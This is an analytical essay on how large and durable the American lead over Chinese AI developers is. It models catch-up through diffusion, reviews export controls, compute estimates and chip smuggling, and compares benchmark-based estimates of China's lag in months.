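The follower also cannot overtake the leader just by learning from it. As the gap closes, the follower has less to copy, and once the two are level it has nothing to copy. It overtakes only if its own research is faster than the leader's total progress. In the example, the leader could halve its speed and stay ahead, though its lead would shrink from 6 units to 2.2. The follower would overtake only if the leader slowed to less than a fifth of its original speed.

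A faster leader opens a larger gap, but its lead in months hardly changes. If the leader doubles its speed and nothing else changes, the gap settles at 13.5 units. The leader now covers 2 units a month, so the follower is 6.8 months behind instead of 6. However high the leader's constant speed, the lag never settles above 1/d, or about 7.5 months in this example. This assumes that the follower keeps absorbing the same share of the gap each month even when the leader's AI is advancing much faster. Bostrom's argument that followers can fall too far behind to imitate gives some reason to doubt this assumption.

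### If the leader stops

When the leader halts, v is zero and the gap starts to close. The catch-up time is

ln(1 + dG/a)/d

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows the months after a halt in the same example, with the gap and the gains in the same units.

| Months after the halt | Gap | Follower's monthly gain from own research | Follower's monthly gain from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
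| 0 | 6.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. It starts at the leader's old speed and slows to a fifth of that by the end, because the leader no longer produces anything new to learn from.

Gan uses this slowdown to infer how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would cover a six-month lag in six months. The more it relies on the leader, the more it slows down after a halt, and the further its catch-up time exceeds its lag. If u stands for dG/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt, then

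catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

If the lag is 6 months and the catch-up time is 12 months, this ratio is 2, and u must be about 3.9. The follower then gets 3.9 units of progress from the leader for every unit from its own research, so diffusion supplies about 80% (3.9/4.9) of its progress.

Gan took the 6-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of how AI might develop. Both figures are the group's judgments, not measurements. The project gave a range of 4 to 8 months for the lag. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, a 4-month lag implies that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress, and an 8-month lag implies 58%.

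Nobody has observed such a catch-up time, because no leading country has stopped. The estimate of almost eight months for Kimi-K3 to reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview can't substitute for one, because it assumes that Chinese models continue on their trend, whereas in Gan's model a follower slows down as soon as the leader stops.

The 80% figure may be too high. In Gan's full model, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, and the follower does only as much research of its own as it could with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Chinese companies seem to have had more than that. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. DeepSeek would then have had about 7% as much as Google and 10 to 20% as much as OpenAI. These figures are rough and old, and not all of that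 compute went into AI.

Gan also ran the model for better-equipped followers that are still six months behind. A follower with about 7% of the leader's compute gets 61% of its progress from diffusion and catches up in 9.1 months. A follower with about 18% gets 41% from diffusion and catches up in 7.6 months. So a follower that reached its present position mostly through its own research would catch up sooner if the leader stopped, and would lose less if the leader blocked copying. Evidence that Chinese companies copy less than people think would therefore not mean the American lead is safer.

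### Slowing diffusion

In the model, a leader can also gain time by guarding its secrets. If the leader in the example halves d, through better security and fewer published results, and then halts immediately, the follower needs about 16 months to catch up instead of 12. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up as compute and AI improve, gives 14.9 months.

The effect is larger if the leader keeps advancing, because halving the diffusion then doubles the settled gap from 6 units to 12. Half of that increase takes about ten months, so the leader benefits only if its security holds that long. If the leader instead stops after reaching the new level, the follower needs 24 months to catch up.

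Ending diffusion would lengthen the time needed to close the original gap to about 30 months, since the follower would have to cover 6 units at 0.2 units a month. The lead would also no longer have a limit, because the gap would grow by 0.8 units every month as long as the leader kept moving. The same equation can therefore produce a lead that grows without end when d is zero and one that levels off when d is positive.

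A leader can also slow the follower's own research, for instance by restricting its access to chips. In the example, small cuts to diffusion and to the follower's own research are equally effective. A 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time.

All these results assume that diffusion is smooth, but it also includes sudden events, such as the theft of a model's weights, which could close most of the gap in a day. A constant d can represent the average effect of such events over several years, but it is little help in predicting whether a particular lead will survive until next month.

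### What fits inside the gap

People who expect a decisive lead can accept nearly all of this and still expect one, because even a limited lead may be decisive if the leader's AI is powerful enough. Kokotajlo granted that progress would be continuous but still thought that six months could bring as much technological change as decades ordinarily do.

Continuous progress can also be very fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimeter away. The essay discusses researcher Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expects significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. On that schedule, a follower six months behind would reach full automation when the leader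 was already halfway to the superhuman systems.

In Gan's full model, progress accelerates even more sharply near the end. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering, which Gan scores as 0, to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which Gan scores as 1. The first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second only 3. At the start, a six-month lag is a gap of 0.06. If the follower is still six months behind when the leader reaches 1, it will be at about 0.29, and the gap will have grown twelvefold.

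The model doesn't cover whether that would let the leader dominate anyone. To study agreements, Gan assumes that a country loses its strategic position when its rival overtakes it, and acknowledges that the equations don't show why it would. In one run, a follower secretly passes a leader that is pausing for three years. The leader then resumes and still reaches 1 first, so the breakout would matter only if the follower could use its temporary lead before then.

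Abiri makes a similar concession from the other side. He writes that sacrificing safety rules for speed might be rational if a year of superiority allowed a country to secure its infrastructure or achieve breakthroughs in defense that settled the contest. He doubts that a year would achieve that much, but his figures on how fast models converge can't support that doubt, because they only indicate how long a leader has to use its advantage. With the inputs Gan borrowed, a leader that stopped to use its advantage would have twelve months before the follower caught up, and the follower would close more than two-thirds of the gap by the sixth month.

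## The view that a lead lasts only if chips are kept from rivals

In Gan's model, a leader can hold a follower back by guarding its own knowledge or by slowing the follower's research. People who think a lead depends on chips put more trust in slowing the research, because knowledge leaks and a follower can't train or run a model without chips.

### Amodei's condition

Amodei wrote his essay in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its cheap rival to OpenAI's o1. He disagreed with the many people who took the release as proof that the export controls had failed. He guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of training a model of a given quality by about three-quarters every year, but companies were not buying fewer chips as a result. They were training better models for the same money, because better models are worth so much more. He therefore expected AI smarter than almost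 all humans to need millions of chips, even with DeepSeek's discoveries.

Amodei thinks China could pull ahead if it also gets millions of chips, because it has a large industrial base and could direct more talent and money to military uses. Without those chips, he thinks the United States and its allies would be ahead "at least temporarily". He considers a durable advantage possible, but it would have to come from AI improving AI, not from the chips alone.

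### Two versions of 2028

Anthropic developed the argument further in a May 2026 paper that describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip rules, curbed distillation and sped up its use of AI. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China does not match the new American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States has left the loopholes open. Chinese models are a few months behind, but China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces and sells cheap AI around the world.

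Anthropic thinks China can do well in that second future because countries compete in four areas: how capable their best models are, adoption at home, sales abroad, and political stability while the economy changes. It ranks model capability as the most important but concedes that a country with slightly worse models could still come out ahead overall. By that standard, a small lead in models alone does not give a country power over a rival.

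Anthropic argues that a lead can last because an advantage in chips becomes an advantage in algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute, so a company with more chips can run more experiments and find more improvements. Each improvement then lets it get more out of its chips. Anthropic expects this cycle to speed up as AI models take over more of the research.

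The loop gives the leader a second advantage only if the leader keeps its improvements to itself. Amodei predicted that American and Chinese companies would both soon be using DeepSeek's efficiency gains. If improvements spread that easily, the leader's extra experiments help its rivals too, and its only remaining advantage is in chips.

Anthropic sells access to frontier models that compete with cheap Chinese ones, so it would gain from the policies it recommends: fewer chips for Chinese companies, laws against distillation, and government help in selling American AI abroad. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has the opposite interest, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for selling more chips to China. These interests don't show who is right, but they are a reason to look at figures from other sources.

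### Equal models, unequal numbers

A lead in chips could also matter without a lead in models. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025), Lennart Heim expected Chinese models to match the best American ones that year, but thought this would be neither permanent nor decisive. Heim, who then led research on compute at a RAND center, pointed out that even American companies use only a fraction of their chips to train frontier models, so a country with few chips can still produce an excellent model by concentrating them. He compared this to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still make a flagship product but can't make many units or try out many new products.

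Heim suggests thinking of AI systems as remote employees. The number a country can employ depends on its chips, so with ten times China's compute, the United States could put about ten times as many to work in drug discovery, logistics and AI research. He expects this to compound into a broader economic advantage.

His forecast that Chinese models would catch up was too early, since most estimates in autumn 2026 still put them about six months behind. But the shortage has appeared where he predicted. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes slowdowns, usage limits and dropped connections at Chinese AI companies in the summer of 2025. Moonshot had to acknowledge publicly that its new Kimi K2 was very slow.

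### Ten times or fifty times

Estimates of the American advantage in compute differ mostly because they count different things. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, has published one figure for the chips each country produces and another for the compute each can use to train AI. The training figure appears in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud"). 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and publishes on the risks of AI, has also estimated production.

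| American advantage | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about 10 times | total compute in early 2025 | Heim |
| about 11 times | compute each side could use if Washington tightened its restrictions | a study cited by Anthropic |
| about 16 times | compute for training AI in 2026 | Institute for Progress, in ServerNews |
| 21 to 49 times | compute produced in 2026, with no exports to China and no smuggling | Institute for Progress |
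| about 50 times | compute each country makes | 80,000 Hours |

The lower figures count the compute each side can use, and the higher ones count what it makes. The difference is large because China gets most of its compute from American designs. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress puts China's total at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% of the 2027 total on chips designed in the United States. (Analysts use the H100, an Nvidia chip that has needed an American license for export to China since 2022, as a unit of compute.) ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a lower total of about 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, by adding up domestic production, legal and illegal imports, and chips rented abroad. A second ChinaTalk analyst reached nearly the same total by estimating how much compute Chinese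 users need, though he admitted to a good deal of guesswork.

By either count, China already has compute equivalent to millions of H100s, which is what Amodei hoped to prevent. His condition may still hold for individual Chinese companies, because the total is divided among many companies and they need much of it to serve customers.

China's own production is small by comparison. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, would make 800,000 of them in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's output of computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia is growing faster. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's output to be less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026. Huawei is limited mainly by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory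 that AI chips need. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if the company could use only Chinese-made memory.

### What chips are worth in months

80,000 Hours reports that on compute alone, researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind. Distillation recovers roughly half of that, which 80,000 Hours compares to having four times as many chips. These figures fit a simple rule. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13/4, or 3.25 months:

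lag in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

Four times as many chips is two doublings, or 6.5 months, half of 13. The rule uses a few rounded numbers, so it gives only a rough sense of scale.

The rule suggests that the United States could achieve a 12-month lead, the bottom of Anthropic's range, if Chinese companies could no longer distill American models. That lead would need a compute ratio of 13, and the present ratio is 16. A 24-month lead would need a ratio of about 170, roughly ten times the present one. The rule also implies that a constant ratio produces a constant lag. For the lead to lengthen, the United States would have to keep increasing the ratio or use its extra compute to find better algorithms that China cannot copy.

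### How Chinese companies get American chips

Amodei doubted that smugglers could supply millions of chips. He thought they could hide a billion dollars' worth but would struggle to hide ten billion. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute at the time. Amodei valued 50,000 chips of this generation at about a billion dollars, so at his price the median is worth about $13 billion.

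Prosecutors have uncovered parts of this trade. According to Anthropic, they charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which smugglers relabeled Nvidia chips with an invented brand and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. Trade statistics suggest there may be more smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

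The largest single failure Heim describes was in chip manufacturing, not the smuggling of finished chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips for American designers, produced about three million pieces of processor silicon for a firm that was secretly buying for Huawei. Heim puts their combined computing power at about a million H100s.

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. 80,000 Hours reports that they had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train their flagship models in South-East Asian data centers. This was legal when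 American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access will supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

But enforcement can work. After the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits for AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

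### The rules of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a rule restricting the rental of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarize the rule. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will give such a company more than a set amount of computing power, roughly that of 750 H100s. The limit applies to linked data centers taken together, and to other firms that train models on a Chinese company's behalf. It also covers chips that a foreign data center already has, if the center later starts renting them out in this way. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license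 too, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States.

The rule took effect on November 19. Reuters then reported, in an article The Business Times ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that the Chinese AI company Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to American companies' defenses against distillation. The chip rule can hardly have caused it, because the rule was only days old and gave existing data-center operators 90 days to obtain licenses. The same person thought the rule could push the release back further, from the end of the year to early 2027 or later.

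Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its computing power, mostly abroad. It usually leaves six months between major releases and expects twelve or more if it loses overseas access entirely. A person with knowledge of the company estimated that Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. A second person said that defenses against distillation had already slowed Moonshot down. Reuters' sources therefore attribute the slowdown so far to these defenses against copying, and expect the chip rule to cause delays later. These sources are all unnamed, and Moonshot may find other computing power, since it is trying to rent more in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

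Judging by the national figures, the effect would be smaller than Moonshot fears. If China lost all its rented compute today, about 1 million of its 4.6 million H100 equivalents, its lag would grow by only a little over one month under the rule of 3.25 months per doubling. At the end of 2027, when rented compute may reach 2.8 million out of 8.8 million, losing all of it would add just under two months. But these averages probably understate the effect, because the companies with China's best models seem to depend unusually heavily on the newest American chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher whom Singh cites, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from exporting to China.

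### The case that controls backfire

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may speed up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to do more with less. Chan told Congress that Chinese companies focus on efficiency partly because they lack compute and capital, and that China is trying to build nearly every part of the chip supply chain at home in the face of the controls.

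But efficiency, like falling training costs, does not narrow the gap if the leader uses the same methods. Chinese companies make those methods easier to copy when they release their models openly.

Domestic chips are a more serious challenge. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese designs will make up nearly 90% of AI chip sales in China in 2026, up from 45% in 2025. The bank UBS is more cautious and expects 83% in 2027 and 88% in 2028, according to World Journal's *瑞銀：中國算力大爆發 國產AI晶片市占2028年上看88％*. TrendForce's forecast is hard to reconcile with the same article's shipment figures for the first half of 2026, when Nvidia still shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, about a third of the market, and Huawei shipped 572,000.

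Market share is also a poor measure of whether China has enough chips. UBS expects Chinese makers to ship 5.5 million in 2028 and still fall 20 to 30% short of demand. Alina Polyakova of the Center for European Policy Analysis mentions another forecast, that Huawei alone could meet half of China's demand for compute by 2028. Huawei could do this while producing only a few percent as much as Nvidia, which supplies the much larger American market. Self-sufficiency would make the export controls useless as a threat, but it would not by itself give China as much compute as the United States.

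Forecasts of rapid growth also differ on which part of a chip is hardest to make. SemiAnalysis calculates in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC, China's main chipmaker, could produce tens of millions of processors a year for Huawei if it used all its advanced capacity for them, but that wouldn't help without enough memory. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030. It expects the main limit after that to be the chips themselves, which it thinks will trail Nvidia's by three to four years.

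Chinese chips are already good enough for some uses. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that DeepSeek designed its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei chips. Training models on them is harder. In 2025 DeepSeek had to delay a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure*, and Anthropic cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips.

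Cheap electricity makes weaker chips more usable. Heim estimates that China would need 300,000 of Huawei's best 2025 chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's, which would take more power and engineering. China can supply the power. The Next Web (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index puts China ahead of the United States in energy infrastructure. But power cannot make up for missing chips while memory is scarce. Power will matter more if China can make weaker chips in very large numbers.

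The controls have probably given Chinese chipmakers more customers and more urgency, but it is hard to say how much. Anthropic points out that Beijing's big chip programs began years before the controls. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect China's own chip industry. Lifting the controls therefore probably would not end China's drive for self-sufficiency.

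### A lead that needs guarding

A lead based on export controls needs constant upkeep, unlike the self-sustaining lead that Bostrom and Aschenbrenner describe, in which each advance makes the next one easier for the leader and harder for rivals to match. Heim lists gaps in the controls that Washington closed late. The first rules let Nvidia sell China slightly modified chips, and after news of a coming restriction leaked, Chinese companies stockpiled several years' worth of memory. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* names four more bills meant to preserve the American lead, including one to extend the controls to remote access.

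Keeping chips from rivals also depends on other governments. The Netherlands has to keep blocking sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Malaysia has to enforce its permits. The American government may reverse its own policy, as it did when it approved sales of the H200.

Some controls also reduce Washington's leverage. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that letting Chinese companies rent American compute allows Washington to see what they are doing and threaten to cut them off later. A government can order a data center to stop serving a customer, but it can't recall a chip that is already in China.

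Even export controls that kept every American chip out of China would not stop it from eventually making equally good ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese "fast follow" strategy, which accepts a lag in compute and models for about ten years while the country catches up in chipmaking. If that estimate is right, the controls could preserve a lead for a decade at most, far short of the permanent advantage claimed.

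Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans by 2027. In his argument, if such AI then speeds up its own development, chip controls have to hold only until that process is well under way, not for a decade. If the AI does not speed up its own development, the United States gets a lead of perhaps a year and has to keep defending it.

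## How long the American lead is and whether it is growing

Export controls, secrecy and faster research should all affect how far Chinese models trail American ones. Several organizations try to measure this gap, and most estimates from 2026 fall between three and nine months. The estimates differ partly because the gap is larger for some abilities than others and partly because organizations measure it differently.

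### From scores to months

The most detailed estimates start from the ECI, which assumes that one number, a model's capability, predicts its results on every benchmark. Each benchmark has a difficulty, meaning the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, meaning how steeply scores rise around that point. The usual formula for a model of this kind is

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

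where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is its slope. Epoch AI fits all these numbers together to the available results. scaling01 prefers this to an average of test scores because it takes account of how hard each test is and doesn't require every model to have taken every test.

To turn scores into a lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that open-weight model, and counted the days since. The lag averaged four months.

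"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples the benchmark results at random, allowing repeats, and re-estimates every model's score each time. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older frontier model if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these samples. If Epoch AI had required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months.

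Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 on November 18, 2025, so the lag was at least five months by the strict rule. But these scores are uncertain by several points in either direction. If Kimi K2.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro in just one out of 20 redraws of the scores, the lenient rule would count the two as level and measure a shorter lag, starting from a later American model.

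Epoch AI also found an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% range of 7 to 11. The frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so 8 points is a little over six months of progress, which agrees better with the strict rule.

For China, Epoch AI used another method, which treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point of each other. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, yet Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at only three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The lenient rule accounts for some of the difference, as do American open-weight models, which were sometimes ahead of the Chinese ones. In the summer of 2024, for example, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model scored 128.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 125.5.

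### The estimates

Other estimates use different tests. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measures how well models can attack computer systems. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results from Epoch's own cyber index and from a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. scaling01 and yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, both used the Intelligence Index from the company Artificial Analysis, a weighted average of test scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

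80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* give overall figures for the American lead in late 2026. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a September estimate from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and a warning that China's lag could reach nine months.

| Date | Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
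|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | open-weight models, ECI, 5% rule | 3 |
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese models, ECI, one-point rule | 7 (range 4–14) |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | open-weight models, ECI | 4 by the 5% rule, 6 by the strict rule |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | 4–7 |
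| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi-K3, preliminary ECI | 4.4–5.3 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi-K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Ahmed | overall estimate | 3–6 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | open-weight models, furniture test | about 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6–7 |
| Late November 2026 | Ahmed | Chinese models | could reach 9 |
| Late 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Chinese models, dozens of tests | 6.5 |
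| Late 2026 | ChinaTalk | Chinese models, by release date | 6–7 |

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are open-weight models from Z.ai. The rows are not independent of one another, since ChinaTalk's figure rests largely on Epoch AI's.

### Why the figures disagree

The measured size of the American lead depends heavily on the test. In July, scaling01 measured Kimi-K3 at about five months behind on the ECI but about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index. That index gives 58% of its weight to agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) and short coding problems, where Chinese models are strong. Moonshot's announcement of Kimi-K3 listed 35 benchmarks, of which 24 tested agents or vision and none tested cyber ability, biology or very long texts. Kimi-K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30 of them. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics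 problems, it did worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old.

SPAR (2026), a research group, compared 447 models and found that the gap between the two countries varies almost fivefold depending on the measure used.

Public tests may also make the follower look closer than it is. According to *How far behind are open models*, public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, compared with private tests whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models work harder to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks. If Epoch AI's own estimate of four months were too low by the same factor, the actual gap would be nearly eight months.

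Private tests can overstate the lag, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. The post's author, who runs one of the private tests, thinks the main testers are careful about this. The post's data show essentially the same trend on public and private tests, so the choice between them affects the estimated size of the lag more than whether it appears to be growing or shrinking.

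Exaggerated claims by Chinese companies don't explain the difference. SPAR found that companies' self-reported scores average 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

Percentages are even harder to interpret than months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October, "the lowest on record". On the ECI, scaling01's estimates put Kimi-K3 3.4% below Claude Mythos Preview, but the ECI has no natural zero, so a small percentage can represent a large difference in capability. Even GPT-4 is only 16% below GPT-5, which OpenAI released two and a half years later.

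Test scores also bunch together near the maximum, as they did in Abiri's figures. For a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 0.2, the formula above gives a score of 95% for a model 15 points above the benchmark's difficulty and 99% for a model 25 points above it. The two models are about eight months of frontier progress apart, but their scores differ by only four percentage points.

Estimates based on release dates also leave out models that American companies have not yet released. Claude Mythos Preview was available to Anthropic's employees by February 24, 2026, six weeks before selected partners got it. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lag, which would make it eight or nine months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The adjustment is one person's judgment, but unreleased models matter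 to whether a lead becomes decisive, because a company can use them for its own research before anyone outside can test them.

A model can be only months behind the best models and still be much less capable. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February on narrow cyber tasks. On cyber ranges, which are longer exercises, it matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. That gives the lag of four to seven months. But in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever recorded. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes' findings are compatible because the lag doesn't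 measure how much the best models had improved since February.

### How long it took to match particular models

Another way to measure the lead is to time how long it takes a Chinese model to pass a given American one. The first two rows below combine Epoch AI's analysis of China with Epoch's later scores. The GPT-5 row comes from those later scores, and the GPT-5.3 Codex row comes from scaling01's estimates.

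| American model | Release | Chinese model | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | first one to pass it, May 2024 | 14 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | about 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi-K3, July 2026 | 5.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | none by late November 2026 | more than 7 so far |

Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 and o3 scored 147.3, a difference well within the margin of error. No Chinese model had passed o3 in Epoch AI's data to December 2025, so Chinese developers probably took eight to nine months after o3's release to catch up with it. They took about 13 months if counted from December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, four months before releasing it.

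These waits are usually longer than the lag. GPT-5 was eight and a half months old when Kimi K2.6 passed it, but the lag by the strict rule was about five months because GPT-5 had stayed at the frontier for part of that time. The waits are closer to a catch-up time, except that the leader kept advancing and the follower could keep learning from newer models.

80,000 Hours blurs this distinction when it tells readers that whatever worries them about the most powerful American AI, they should expect it from China about six months later. The six-month mark for Claude Mythos Preview had already passed, yet the same article still expected a Chinese equivalent "within months". A jump like the one in April takes longer to match than the lag suggests.

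tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, object to all such figures for another reason. They want to know what the gap would be if American companies slowed down, and that depends on how much of China's ability is homegrown and how much comes from American chips and models. The record so far cannot answer this, because American companies as a group have kept releasing better models throughout.

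### Has the lag changed since 2023?

China's lag shrank between 2023 and 2025. It was 14 months just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024, but the average over the whole period to the end of 2025 was seven months. SPAR concluded in March 2026 that the gap had narrowed substantially since 2023.

It is unclear whether the American lead has grown or shrunk since 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap for open-weight models rose from three months to four, but the first figure is an average over almost three years and the second covers only five months. Measured in points, the gap rose from about 7 to 8, but 7 is within the margin of error of the later estimate.

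Epoch AI also re-estimates all scores in the index as new results come in. Between the October 2025 and May 2026 editions, o3 rose from 144.2 to 147.3 while GPT-5 stayed at 150, so the gap between them shrank from 5.8 points to 2.7 although neither model had changed. A one-point rise in the average gap is too small to mean much when re-estimation can shift scores by this amount.

Other measures give mixed results on whether the lead is growing. AISI's estimate of a 4-to-7-month gap for GLM-5.2 is smaller than the 6 to 10 months it had found in earlier internal tests of open-weight models. But the investor Tunguz (2026) reported that in users' votes on Chatbot Arena, closed models led by an enormous margin in 2023, open models nearly matched them for most of a year after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and closed models pulled ahead again from the start of 2026.

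scaling01's trend lines disagree too. On the ECI, the Chinese trend was six months behind the American one in July and never caught up. On the Artificial Analysis index it was under three months behind and on course to overtake in late 2027. Trend lines like these smooth out the effect of individual releases, but they also miss real breaks, and scaling01 could not tell yet whether Kimi-K3 was an outlier.

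News reports in late November 2026 described a widening American lead. Ahmed reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, a gap of 18 points. In June the gap was 9 points, according to yaroslavvb, with Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GLM-5.2 at 51.

But Artificial Analysis had changed the index in between. Kimi-K3's successor scored lower in November than GLM-5.2 had in June, even though Kimi-K3 itself had scored noticeably higher than GLM-5.2 in July. The new version is evidently harder, and a harder test can widen the gaps between models that scored close together on an easier one, so the doubling from 9 to 18 points doesn't show that the lead doubled.

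A single nine-month reading late in a release cycle is also within the lag's normal variation. Between Chinese releases, the lag grows by a month every month, and it drops when a better Chinese model comes out. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. American models passed Kimi-K3's level in February or March, so if no Chinese company had improved on Kimi-K3 by late November, the lag would have been about nine months.

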